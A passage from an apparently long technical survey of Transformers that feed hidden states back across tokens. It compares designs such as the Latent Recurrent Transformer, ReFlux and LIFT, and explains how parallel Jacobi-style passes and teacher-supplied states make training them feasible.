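| PonderLM-2, one thought position | 2.1 | 0.797 | 0.752 |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | 1.1 | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer, twice the layers | 2.2 | 0.780 | 0.741 |
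| Latent Recurrent Transformer, one thought position | 2.3 | 0.783 | 0.742 |

Feedback alone matched or slightly outperformed doubling the layers of an ordinary Transformer, and took about half the time per token. Adding one thought position to the model with feedback then gave 83% to 95% of the gain from doubling that model's layers, with about half as many parameters. When Huang and colleagues removed the connection to the next token, results fell towards those of PonderLM-2.

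The models in the table did not all use the same amount of training computation. When Huang and colleagues equalised it, the model with one thought position reached 0.718 bits per byte at the largest budget, compared with 0.717 for an ordinary Transformer with twice the layers and 0.729 for one that ran its layers twice. The deeper ordinary model had trained on about twice as much unique text. In the model with feedback, adding layers still worked slightly better than adding thought positions, and the gap grew with more training data. Thought positions are therefore most useful when memory for parameters is scarce, but they give up latent feedback's main advantage in decoding, which is that it adds hardly any time.

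### A separate stream in each layer

In *Latent Lattice Language Models*, Duggal, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each layer a second state that stays in that layer, persists across tokens and changes with each one. This state influences the layer's attention, feed-forward network and cache entries. The usual hidden state still passes up through the stack. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a related design in which each layer's state passes through that layer's feed-forward network as it moves from position to position.

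Such a stream addresses the depth problem differently from the other designs, by letting layer 5 update its own earlier result. A changing state can then remain at the same depth and avoid the upward drift that Mozer and colleagues describe. However, the stream alone does not bring results from layer 30 down to layer 5, so it solves only part of the access problem.

In a model with 406 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the streams lowered perplexity from 15.41 to 14.40. To keep the number of parameters equal, Duggal and colleagues reduced the ordinary hidden states from 1,024 to 932 numbers. Without the streams, two other improvements to the connections between layers lowered perplexity more, to 14.22. Adding the streams to that model lowered it to 13.61, so they evidently contribute something that better connections do not.

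### Adding feedback to frozen models

It is also possible to return states inside a trained model without changing its weights. Recirculation, a 2026 method by Mozer and others, writes the state of a deep layer $s$ back to a shallower layer $d$. As Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, describe it, the shallow state becomes

$$\tilde{h}^d = \beta\, h^d + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert h^d \rVert}{\lVert h^s \rVert}\, h^s$$

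The fraction rescales the deep state to the size of the shallow one, and $\alpha$ controls its weight. The experimenter chooses the layers and both factors.

Each hidden state is a running sum, so the deep state still contains much of what the shallow layer already has. Ye and colleagues therefore suggest feeding back only what the layers in between added, $\Delta = h^s - h^d$. They compared the possible signals in four frozen models, keeping the layers and strengths the same. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the signal went from layer 18 to layer 9 with $\alpha = 0.15$. The table gives perplexity on web text.

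| Signal written back | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.77 | 23.69 | 42.97 | 25.56 |
| The shallow state itself | 31.11 | 23.90 | 43.45 | 25.60 |
| The full deep state | 29.70 | 22.79 | 41.46 | 24.63 |
| Only the difference $\Delta$ | 29.21 | 21.86 | 40.23 | 24.03 |

The difference $\Delta$ worked best in every model. But with a single connection, the full deep state and the difference are closely related signals. Since $h^s = h^d + \Delta$, writing back the full deep state amounts to writing back $\Delta$ more weakly while also amplifying the shallow state. Part of the advantage may therefore come from using the same strength for both. The case for $\Delta$ is stronger with several connections, where the benefit of full states soon levelled off while the benefit of differences kept growing.

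Ye and colleagues built a method called ReFlux on this idea. A small trained network, the router, uses the preceding block of text to select among many possible connections and set their strengths. The language model stays frozen. In one version, the model runs over the same tokens again with the returned signals, which resembles recurrent depth. This version raised average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks by 2.1 to 2.3 points, and by 4.7 points on questions that require several facts. In the streaming version, the signals go to later tokens, as in latent feedback. This version kept most of the benefit and took only 2% to 8% longer per token.

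These results show that a model does not always need extensive training to use its own hidden states as inputs. A frozen model can benefit if the signal is weak, has the right size and enters a middle layer, where the vectors resemble the signal more than token embeddings do. But the benefit shrank as texts got longer, and it is unclear how much more the model could gain if it were trained to produce states for feedback.

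### The designs side by side

In the table, $d$ is the length of a hidden state.

| Design | Signal | Entry point | Added parameters | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Transformer | Fixed mixture of all layers, from all earlier positions | Attention in every layer | One number per layer and one for the embedding | From the start |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | Top state | Input, through a gate set by the token | Two $d \times d$ matrices | Late pretraining |
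| *Recycler* | Hidden state of the previous token | Input, added to the embedding | Small adapter | Pretraining or later |
| T2MLR | State after a middle layer, with traces of older ones | An earlier middle layer | About $5d^2$ | Pretraining or fine-tuning |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | State from one chosen layer | Keys, values and running sum in every layer | 0.3%, or about 5% with separate matrices | From the start |
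| The same with thought positions | Top state | As above, and as the input at thought positions | About 5% | From the start |
| Turbo Connection | States from several deep layers | Several shallower layers | 15 to 45 small maps | Fine-tuning |
| Attention Latent Feedback | Weighted outputs from the same depth and deeper, plus the top state | Every part of every layer, and the input | Small maps and one $d \times d$ matrix | Last quarter of pretraining |
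| Latent Lattice | Separate state in each layer | The same layer | None in total, since the main stack is narrower | From the start |
| Recirculation | State from one deep layer | One shallower layer | None | None, model frozen |
| ReFlux | Differences between deep and shallow states | Several shallower layers | Small router | Router only, model frozen |

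## How can repeated parallel passes train a model with feedback?

Most of these designs return a state at every position, which makes them hard to train. Teacher forcing supplies the tokens in advance but not the returned states, each of which depends on the one before. A text of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 4,096 runs of the model, one after another.

Training must then follow the same chain backwards. To adjust the weights, it has to work out how a change in the state at position $s$ would affect the state at a later position $t$. Along the feedback path, this effect is a product with one factor per step:

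$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_s} = \prod_{j=s+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}$$

This is backpropagation through time. Coconut uses it across only a handful of runs, but here it spans all 4,096. The main problem is time, because graphics processors are fast only when they work on many positions at once. Memory is less of a problem, since ordinary training also stores results for every position. Gradients are also hard to control when they are multiplied by many factors in a row. Twenty factors of 0.5 shrink a gradient to about a millionth of its size, while twenty factors of 1.2 make it 38 times larger. Cai and colleagues describe full backpropagation through texts of 2,048 tokens as computationally intractable.

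### Guessing the states and correcting them

Parallel passes avoid the chain by starting with a guess for every state and correcting all the guesses at once. Pass 1 runs the model over the whole text without feedback, which produces a first version of the state at every position. Pass 2 shifts these states one position to the right, so that position 5 receives the state from position 4, and runs the model over all positions again. Pass 3 does the same with the states from pass 2. If $e_t$ is the token embedding and $F$ stands for a run through the model, including its attention to earlier positions in the same pass, then

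$$h_t^{(1)} = F(e_t), \qquad h_t^{(k)} = F\!\left(e_t,\, h_{t-1}^{(k-1)}\right)$$

The number in brackets counts passes. Mathematicians use the same method, Jacobi iteration, to solve systems of equations.

Position 1 has no predecessor, so pass 1 computes its state exactly. Pass 2 feeds that state to position 2, so the first two positions are now exact. Each further pass makes one more position exact, as Xiong and colleagues show by induction. This holds with attention too, because position 3 attends only to positions 1 to 3, whose inputs are all exact by pass 3.

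*Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (2020) shows that Jacobi iteration solves any chain of $T$ steps within $T$ passes. This guarantee alone is of little use for training, because a text of 4,096 tokens could still need 4,096 sequential passes, as many as reading it one token at a time, and each pass processes the whole text. The method saves time only if the states come close to their exact values after a few passes.

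### When a few passes are enough

A recurrence with a single number as its state shows what this depends on:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Suppose the input is 1 at position 1 and 0 at the next five positions. The exact states are then $1, a, a^2, a^3, a^4, a^5$. The table shows the states after each pass and the largest error at any position.

| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Largest error, $a = 0.5$ | Largest error, $a = 1.2$ |
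|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 2.488 |
| 2 | 1 | $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 2.488 |
| 3 | 1 | $a$ | $a^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 2.488 |
| 4 | 1 | $a$ | $a^2$ | $a^3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 2.488 |
| 5 | 1 | $a$ | $a^2$ | $a^3$ | $a^4$ | 0 | 0.031 | 2.488 |
| 6 | 1 | $a$ | $a^2$ | $a^3$ | $a^4$ | $a^5$ | 0 | 0 |

The influence of the first input travels one position per pass. With $a = 0.5$, it halves at every step, so the error left after each pass gets smaller. After ten passes, the largest error is below 0.001 however long the text is. With $a = 1.2$, the influence grows as it travels, and the error at the last position stays at 2.488 until the final pass. In a text of 100 positions, that error would be about 69 million.

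If there are inputs at every position, pass $k$ takes into account only the latest $k$ of them:

$$h_t^{(k)} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} a^i x_{t-i}$$

In a language model, the state is a long vector and the update is not linear, so no single number plays the role of $a$. Whether a few passes are enough still depends on whether a small change in the returned state leads to a smaller or larger change in the next one.

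Transformers have an advantage over the simple recurrence because attention gives every position direct access to all earlier tokens in every pass. Only information that depends on feedback has to travel one position at a time. *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* similarly found Jacobi iteration more useful in networks with many long-range connections than in those where each step depends mostly on the previous one.

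### How the Full-bandwidth Transformer learns to use feedback

Wang and colleagues trained their model, which returns the top state to the input, with one to four passes per batch of text. They compute the usual next-token loss after every pass. If $\ell_k$ is the loss after pass $k$, a batch with $K$ passes minimises

$$\ell_1 + \frac{\ell_2 + \ell_3 + \dots + \ell_K}{K-1}$$

With three passes, the loss on the first pass gets half the total weight, and the losses on the other two get a quarter each. The first-pass loss keeps the model able to work without feedback, which it must do to process a prompt in a single pass.

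The gradient also flows back from each pass into the earlier ones. Suppose pass 2 predicts the token after position 10 badly. Training then adjusts how the model uses the state from position 9 and how pass 1 produces that state. The model can thus learn to put information into its states that the next position will need. In a test with 10 billion training tokens, Wang and colleagues blocked this gradient. The second pass still improved on the first, but by much less. Keeping the gradient takes more memory, and with $K$ passes the gradient can cross at most $K-1$ feedback steps, so it reaches back over only a few tokens.

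Each pass takes about as long as an ordinary training step. On eight Nvidia B200 processors, a step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two, 1.13 with three and 1.53 with four. Wang and colleagues therefore use one pass for the first 75% of the batches, two for the next 22% and three for the last 3%. This averages 1.28 passes per batch and, by these timings, takes about 30% longer than ordinary training.

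Starting late also means that training can begin from an ordinary, partly trained model. The drawback is a shorter multi-pass stage, and in the 10-billion-token test the gain from feedback grew with the length of that stage. Alternating between single-pass and multi-pass batches worked less well than keeping them in separate stages. When the second pass is introduced, its loss is higher than the first pass's. It should then fall below the first pass's loss, which Wang and colleagues use as a check that the model is learning to use its own states.

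Two further measures make training more like actual use. In use, the model runs over the prompt once, so prompt positions receive only plain embeddings, while generated positions also receive a returned state. In an ordinary second training pass, however, every position except the first receives a returned state. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a random point in the text for each later pass and use only plain embeddings up to that point. They also add a random number between −0.02 and 0.02 to each number in the returned state, so that the model learns to tolerate small errors that could otherwise build up over a long reply.

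The evidence for these two measures is modest. In models trained on one billion tokens, the noise lowered the loss slightly but had no visible effect on stability. The Full-bandwidth Transformer had a lower loss on held-out text when Xiong and colleagues left out the plain beginnings. But their test applied feedback throughout each text, so it did not include the switch from plain embeddings to returned states that plain beginnings are meant for. Wang and colleagues also tried to keep the size of the top state constant and make it resemble an embedding, but they did not test whether these steps help.

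### Stability beyond the trained depth

A model trained with two or three passes may have to feed back states for thousands of tokens when it generates text. To test whether it can, Wang and colleagues ran one-billion-parameter models for many more passes than they were trained with and checked whether the loss and the states stabilized.

| Training tokens | Batches with one pass | Other batches | Result of further passes |
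|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 75% | 25% with two | Loss and states became unstable |
| 200 billion | 75% | 22% with two, 3% with three | Loss stayed flat through 30 feedback steps |
| 400 billion | 75% | 22% with two, 3% with three | Unstable |
| 400 billion | 75% | 22% with two, 3% with four | Stable |
| 400 billion | 75% | 25% with three | Stable |

At 200 billion tokens, replacing a few two-pass batches with three-pass batches kept the model stable even after 1,000 passes. The changes in the states from one pass to the next shrank to a small, steady level, and the model wrote replies of hundreds of tokens without breaking down.

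The third pass may matter so much because it is the first in training to receive states computed with feedback. In two-pass training, the returned states always come from pass 1, which has no feedback. When the model generates text, nearly every returned state comes from a run that itself received feedback, so a model trained with only two passes has to handle unfamiliar inputs from the second generated token on.

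This doesn't explain why the schedule that worked at 200 billion tokens failed at 400 billion. Whether a third pass is needed also depends on the design. Xiong and colleagues trained both the Full-bandwidth Transformer and their own Attention Latent Feedback with two passes in the last quarter of training. Further passes raised the Full-bandwidth Transformer's loss but lowered Attention Latent Feedback's. Training Attention Latent Feedback with a third pass barely improved it. The designs may behave differently because Attention Latent Feedback depends less on the returned state. It keeps the ordinary token embedding and initially mixes in only 1% of feedback in each part of a layer, whereas the Full-bandwidth Transformer uses the token only to scale the returned state. In the simple recurrence, weaker dependence corresponds to a smaller $a$.

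Nobody has explained why about three passes are enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that it helps to keep the tokens fixed, so that only part of the input changes between passes, and to train on the output of every pass. They say the exact reason is unclear and call their schedule a heuristic.

### The fixed points that suggested the idea

The states have reached a fixed point when a further pass no longer changes them. Wang and colleagues trace their method to an observation about fixed points in NextLat, a training method for ordinary Transformers. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) introduced NextLat in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*.

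NextLat trains a small second network alongside the Transformer. From the top state at position $t$ and the next token, this network must predict the top state at position $t+1$:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

After predicting one state, the state predictor uses that prediction to predict the next, and repeats this for several steps. The prediction errors also train the Transformer, which learns to produce states that are easier to predict. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the state predictions and the token predictions are perfect, each state must contain all the information from the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest. An ordinary Transformer does not need to collect all this information in one vector, because it can look up earlier tokens through attention.

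In one experiment, models learned from random taxi routes through Manhattan. All the models predicted legal turns, but after forced detours, the model trained with NextLat still produced valid routes in 95% of cases, compared with 85% for ordinary training. After training, the second network is no longer needed, and the Transformer writes text without feedback.

NextLat's states nearly follow a recurrent rule, although the Transformer computes all of them at once. If every state already equals what the rule would produce from its predecessor, applying the rule again at every position in parallel changes nothing. This suggested to Wang and colleagues that a model could learn a recurrence without processing the text in order. NextLat also gave them evidence that a recurrent rule can generalise to longer sequences. On state-tracking tasks as hard as S5, the Transformer failed on sequences longer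 than those in training, while the small network applied its rule step by step and made no errors at any length.

### How close parallel passes come to exact training

T2MLR, the design by Cai and colleagues with feedback between middle layers, uses many more passes but repeats only the block of layers that has feedback. The layers below the block run once, because feedback never reaches them. The block then runs repeatedly to refine the returned states, and only the last run continues to the top of the model. With 16 refinements of a six-layer block, a 30-layer model performs 126 forward layer computations per token, compared with 510 if all 30 layers were refined. The gradient goes back through only four refinements. Training still took about two to four times as long as training an ordinary Transformer, depending on the size of the block.

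Cai and colleagues chose these numbers by comparing gradients with those from 32 refinements in both directions. Using fewer than eight forward refinements and at most four backward gave very different gradients, while using many more brought little benefit.

They also trained models with exact recurrence, one position at a time, on one billion tokens. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Parameters | Ordinary Transformer | T2MLR, exact training | T2MLR, parallel passes |
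|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 3.951 | 3.908 | 3.907 |
| 360 million | 3.380 | 3.325 | 3.320 |
| 1 billion | 3.156 | 3.115 | 3.110 |

Parallel training did slightly better than exact training, which is strong evidence that the approximate states did no harm. But both versions limited the gradient to four steps, so the comparison can't show what full backpropagation through time would have achieved.

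Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Latent Recurrent Transformer and found a small gap. They used smaller models and texts of only 256 tokens to make exact training feasible. The results are in bits per byte.

| Training | Stages in sequence | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 1 | 1.082 | 1.040 |
| Feedback, interleaved passes | 3 | 1.070 | 1.027 |
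| Feedback, four full passes | 4 | 1.068 | 1.025 |
| Feedback, exact | 256 | 1.066 | 1.023 |

Four passes achieved about 88% of the gain from exact feedback. The rest may require more passes or longer gradients. A larger model with 20 layers had a loss of 0.753 with one extra pass after the first. Three extra passes lowered the loss to 0.749, and a fourth did not lower it further.

Interleaved passes, Huang and colleagues' default method, update the positions in two groups. After a first pass without feedback, the model recomputes the odd-numbered positions using the states from that pass. It stores the new states, then recomputes the even-numbered positions. Position 4 therefore receives a state from position 3 that includes feedback from position 2. Since the model recomputes each position only once, this takes about as much computation as two full passes but carries feedback one step further.

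The extra step made little difference. Interleaved training was slightly better than two full passes on small amounts of data and no better on larger amounts. Dividing the positions into four or eight groups did not help either. In practice, interleaved training took 2.96 times as long as ordinary training, not twice as long, because the groups have to run one after another and smaller groups use the hardware less efficiently.

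Huang and colleagues also tried dividing the text into chunks and returning a state only from one chunk to the next. This needs little extra computation, but with chunks of 64 tokens it lowered the loss only from 0.767 to 0.765, while interleaved training reached 0.754. Most of the benefit evidently depends on giving every token a returned state.

### What short training chains may miss

Ordinary text is an easy test for parallel passes because most predictions don't depend on a long series of exact updates. State tracking is harder. In the light switch problem, one flip near the beginning changes the correct state at every later position, and its influence never fades, as with $a = 1$ in the simple recurrence. A few passes can carry the state only a few positions, unless attention provides a shortcut. The gradient also passes through too few updates to directly reward the model for preserving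 information over hundreds of them.

Huang and colleagues trained four-layer models on sequences of 64 permutations from A5, which are as hard to track as those from S5. An ordinary Transformer tracked the result with at least 90% accuracy over the first five positions, and a model with feedback and interleaved training did so over the first 24. The feedback model had therefore learned an update that worked well beyond the two feedback steps in its training, but not for the whole sequence. T2MLR, which uses 16 refinements by default, learned to track S5 almost perfectly over up to 32 permutations. The two designs differ in other ways, so the number of passes may not explain the difference in results.

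### Parallel passes for continuous thoughts

The same method can speed up training when hidden states replace tokens altogether. According to Wang and colleagues, PonderLM-2, the earlier design that inserts a thought position after each token, fills in the thoughts with repeated passes. Each token takes up two positions, which doubles the length of the text and the key-value cache, so each pass takes more compute than in the Full-bandwidth Transformer.

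PCCoT, published by Haoyi Wu, Zhihao Teng and Kewei Tu in 2025, applies the method to Coconut-style reasoning. As Hao and colleagues designed it, Coconut would need 25 sequential runs to train with 24 continuous thoughts. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes how PCCoT instead updates all 24 thoughts together in three rounds. Only the first few are then certain to match those Coconut would compute in order. The mismatch matters less because PCCoT also refines its thoughts in parallel when it answers questions, so the model trains with the same kind of thoughts that it later uses.

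*MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate mobile phones, uses a similar procedure but blocks the gradient at the thoughts before the last pass. This saves memory but removes the signal that trains earlier passes to return what later passes need, which proved valuable in the Full-bandwidth Transformer. Wang and colleagues think a fixed token at each position helps their passes converge by holding part of the input constant, but positions with continuous thoughts have no such token.

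### Newton's method

Jacobi iteration uses the previous guesses but ignores how an error in one state affects the next. Newton's method takes this into account. If $g_t$ is the current guess for the state at position $t$, and $J_t$ describes how strongly the new state responds to small changes in the previous one, the next guess has to satisfy

$$h_t = F(e_t, g_{t-1}) + J_t\,(h_{t-1} - g_{t-1})$$

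This is a linear recurrence, so a computer can solve it in parallel by merging steps in pairs, as with the swaps in the S5 example. For 4,096 positions, this takes 12 rounds of merging. In the recurrence with a single number, $J_t$ is $a$, and one round of Newton's method gives the exact answer at all positions, even for $a = 1.2$. Setting $J_t$ to zero removes the last term and leaves the formula for the parallel passes. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes Jacobi iteration this way, and *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) extends the comparison into a guide to the whole family of methods.

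ParaRNN, a 2025 method by Federico Danieli and others, trains recurrent networks with Newton's method. According to Wang and colleagues, it performs comparably to Transformers in language modelling, and it too converges in about three rounds. They believe their own approach is significantly more efficient.

For a Transformer with feedback, the difficulty is the size of $J_t$. In the Full-bandwidth Transformer, whose hidden states have 1,536 numbers, $J_t$ is a matrix of about 2.4 million numbers at every position, and merging two steps means multiplying two such matrices. Each state also depends on all earlier positions through attention, so the formula above, which uses only the previous state, would not be exact. Parallel passes only require running the model more times, without computing these matrices.

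## How can a teacher model supply the states in advance?

With parallel passes, the model still has to produce its own states, so each correction requires another run over the text. The states could instead come from another source, as tokens already do in teacher forcing. If every position also came with a ready-made state, one parallel pass would be enough.

A text contains tokens but no states, so Tirosh and colleagues designed the Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT) to take the states from an already trained language model, the teacher. The new model, the student, learns both to use the teacher's states and to produce similar ones itself.

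### From the teacher's predictions to an input

The teacher reads the whole training text in parallel, with its weights frozen. At each position $i$, it calculates a list of scores $o_i$, one for every item in the vocabulary. LIFT keeps the $k$ highest scores, divides them by a temperature $\tau$ and applies softmax:

$$s_{i+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{top}_k(o_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

The result is the teacher state for the next position. The language models use $k = 1{,}024$ and $\tau = 1.5$. With the earlier example "So long and thanks for" and $k = 3$, the calculation looks like this:

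| | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Kept and divided by 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.07 | removed |
| State for position 6 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0 |

At position 6, the student receives this state together with the actual token. The state is the same whether the text continues with "all" or "the", because it records what the teacher predicted from positions 1 to 5 alone. It therefore doesn't reveal any word that the student still has to predict.

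The teacher's states don't depend on the student, so the student can process all positions at once. In the largest experiment, teacher and student have 16 layers each, so a forward run through both takes 32 serial steps, whatever the length of the text. Exact feedback over 4,096 tokens would take 65,536 serial steps. Training doesn't require gradients for the teacher, so running it adds only about a third to the computation of an ordinary training step when both models are the same size.

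### Why the state is a list of probabilities

Most designs with latent feedback return hidden states. Tirosh and colleagues chose probabilities because each position in the list means the same thing in any two models with the same tokenizer. The 50th number, for example, is always the probability of the same vocabulary item. Positions in a hidden state have no such shared meaning, since each model develops its own internal representation during training. The student would have to learn to predict the teacher's representation, and in early trials hidden states did prove harder to predict.

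Probabilities are also convenient after training because the student already calculates them to choose its next token, so it can build its own states from them with the same formula.

However, this choice requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, and it limits each state to the information in a next-token prediction. Xiong and colleagues got larger gains from hidden states below the top layer, which probably contain more information. LIFT also doesn't backpropagate through the states, so the teacher determines what they should contain, whereas training in the Full-bandwidth Transformer shapes them to be useful at the next position.

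### Merging the state with the token

LIFT first turns the state into a soft token. In the example, this is 43% of the embedding for "all", 36% of the one for "the" and 21% of the one for "your". Unlike Soft Thinking, LIFT keeps the token as well and merges the two in a small additional network, the fusion layer:

$$u_i = \left[\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i^0)\,;\ \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_s E^\top s_i)\right]$$

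$$\hat{h}_i^0 = h_i^0 + W_d\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g u_i) \odot W_u u_i\right)$$

Here $h_i^0$ is the token embedding, $E$ the matrix of all token embeddings and $E^\top s_i$ the soft token. The square brackets join two vectors end to end, which doubles the length. The matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ produce two mixtures of token and state, and one scales the other element by element. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. $W_d$ reduces the result to the normal length, and the model adds it to the token embedding.

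The token therefore enters as usual, and the state adds a correction that can depend on the token. For example, the fusion layer can represent the mismatch when the text continues with "the" but the teacher favoured "all". The first position has no predecessor, so it receives a learned vector instead of the soft token. With hidden states of length $d$, the fusion layer has $11d^2$ weights. In the model with one billion parameters, that is about 46 million weights, or 3%.

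### What the student learns to predict

The student has two targets at each position, the true next token and the teacher's next state. If $p_i$ stands for the student's probabilities, $o_i$ for its scores and $o_i^\star$ for the teacher's scores, training minimises

$$\sum_i \left(-\log p_i(x_{i+1}) + \lambda\, D_k(o_i^\star \,\|\, o_i)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second, the alignment term, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\lambda = 1.5$ sets its weight. Let $S$ be the set of tokens in the teacher state, $p^\star_\tau$ and $p_\tau$ the two models' probabilities at temperature $\tau$, and $P$ and $Q$ the total probability that teacher and student give to $S$. Then

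$$D_k = \tau^2\left[\sum_{v \in S} p^\star_\tau(v)\,\log\frac{p^\star_\tau(v)}{p_\tau(v)} + (1-P)\,\log\frac{1-P}{1-Q}\right]$$

The last part treats all the tokens outside $S$ as a single outcome. In the example, the teacher gives "all", "the" and "your" together 88% of the probability at temperature 1.5, so the student should leave 12% for all other tokens. Without this part, training would keep pushing the student to lower the probability of those other tokens, making it more confident than the teacher.

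The alignment term alone amounts to knowledge distillation, a common way to train a small model with the help of another. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities only as targets. They carry more information than the single true token, but the student's inputs don't change, and it ends up as an ordinary Transformer. In LIFT, the same probabilities are also an input at the next position, so the student has to use them from the first training step.

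Tirosh and colleagues withhold the states at the start of some training texts so that the student can read a prompt in one parallel pass. This resembles the plain beginnings in the Full-bandwidth Transformer. They draw a random length $m$ for these texts and replace the soft token with a fixed learned vector from position 2 up to position $m$. Because $m$ can equal the length of the text, the student also learns to work without any states.

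### Running on its own states

After training, the student has to feed back its own states instead of the teacher's, and the two differ somewhat. A slightly wrong state can make the next prediction worse, which makes the next state worse too, so errors can build up over a long text.

Recurrent networks have the same problem with tokens, as Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) explained in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. A network that has only received true words in training may write one wrong word and then find itself in a situation it has never met. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, tosses a biased coin for each word in training. The network receives the true previous word with probability $\epsilon_i$ and otherwise a word of its own. At first almost all the words are true ones, and the share falls as training goes on, for example according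 to

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

where $i$ counts the training steps and $k$ sets the speed of the change.

On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding in random words instead of the network's own gave 29.2, so the gain came mostly from training on its own mistakes rather than from added noise. A network that received only its own words from the start of training scored 11.2. On a grammar task, training this way often produced output that was not a valid sentence structure. Early in training, a network's own words are close to random, and it can learn little from them.

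LIFT has two protections against the mismatch. The alignment term keeps the student's states close to the teacher's. Then, for the last 10% of training, Tirosh and colleagues remove the teacher and the alignment term and let the student practise with its own states:

1. The student reads the text without states, and its predictions become the first version of its own states.
2. In half of the training steps, it reads the text again with these states and produces a second version.
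3. It reads the text once more with the latest version. Only this pass has a loss, which is the ordinary next-token loss.

Tirosh and colleagues describe this phase as scheduled sampling for states. It is more abrupt than the original scheduled sampling, because all the states change from the teacher's to the student's at once, but by then the student makes good predictions. The tokens remain the true ones throughout.

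The phase uses parallel passes, as other designs do, but blocks the gradient between them. It may share one of those designs' weaknesses. *The Temporal Residual* (2026), which adds latent feedback to pretrained models, reports that a model trained with few passes performs well with that number but gets worse towards the fixed point, where decoding takes place. Its training therefore uses six passes and sends the gradient through the last two. LIFT's student trains with states that are at most two passes old. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in models that turn noise into an answer in many small steps and feed their own predictions back. In those models, the mismatch grows with the number of repetitions. A confident mistake can be fed back as if it were reliable evidence, and further steps then make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

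In LIFT, the remaining gap is small, at least on ordinary text. The model with 135 million parameters has a perplexity of about 30.6 with its own states, and using the teacher's states lowers it by 0.32. Without the alignment term, the gap is 0.51. Some of the gap is probably due to the teacher's better predictions rather than the mismatch, since the teacher trained on about twice as much text. At one billion parameters, a student that kept the teacher to the end of training still had 73% of LIFT's perplexity gain over an ordinary Transformer, so most of the gain did not depend on the final phase.

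### A test on permutations

The S5 task is a clearer test of what a student can learn from supplied states, because a Transformer with a fixed number of layers should fail on long enough sequences. Tirosh and colleagues gave their models a starting arrangement of five objects and $N$ permutations, each as a single token, and asked for the final arrangement. Guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. The permutations came from a fixed set of 12 that can be combined to produce all 120 possible permutations. All the models had two layers and about two million parameters, and were trained on sequences of up to 16 permutations. The table gives results for 2,000 new sequences per length, averaged over three training runs.

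| Model | How it trained | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All positions in parallel | 5,000 | Fails from length 12 |
| Transformer, longer training | All positions in parallel | 40,000 | Solves lengths up to 6, about 3% at length 12 |
| LIFT-RNN | One position at a time, on its own states | 40,000 | Solves every length up to 16 |
| LIFT, Transformer teacher | On states from the 40,000-step Transformer | 5,000 | 100% at length 12, about half at length 16, fails beyond |
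| LIFT, recurrent teacher | On states from LIFT-RNN | 5,000 | Solves every length up to 16, 96% at length 32, 65% at length 64 |

Even when trained longer, for 200,000 steps, the ordinary Transformer solved only about 10% of the sequences of length 12 and performed at chance on sequences of length 16 or more.

LIFT-RNN has the same architecture as the LIFT students but no teacher. It passes its own probabilities from each position to the next, and the gradient goes back through all of them. It is trained only on the final answer, so the intermediate probabilities can act as a private code for the current arrangement. The student learned to use this code in an eighth of the training steps and then applied it to sequences four times as long as any it had seen, although with growing errors.

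This success depends on a teacher that has already been trained sequentially. Training one is easy for 16 permutations, but nobody has a large language model trained this way. LIFT's language models learn from ordinary Transformers, so the result with the Transformer teacher is more relevant.

That student solved sequences of length 12, where its teacher got about 3% right. The teacher had been trained to give the correct arrangement after every permutation, and it could do so for about the first six. A plausible explanation is that the student learned to start from the last reliable state and used its own two layers for the remaining steps. Later in the sequence, the alignment term would have pulled the student's states towards those of a teacher that was close to guessing. This would also explain why the student failed on sequences longer than 16. Tirosh and colleagues stress that a student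 trained this way does not gain unlimited depth.

The S5 models also differed from the language models in ways that made the task easier to learn. Each state kept up to 256 tokens, enough for all 120 arrangements, and the students received states on every training text. For the last 500 steps, a tenth of the training, the students used their own states, which they computed one position at a time, while the alignment term stayed on. The experiment therefore does not show that the parallel version of this phase would have worked as well.

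### States from written solutions

Written reasoning can also supply states in advance. The trainer knows the whole solution, so a fixed procedure can turn it into vectors before the model sees it. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, do this with a method called CoLaR (Compressed Latent Reasoning). They divide the solution into groups of $c$ tokens and merge the embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_c$ of each group into one vector:

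$$e_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\sum_{j=1}^{c} e_j$$

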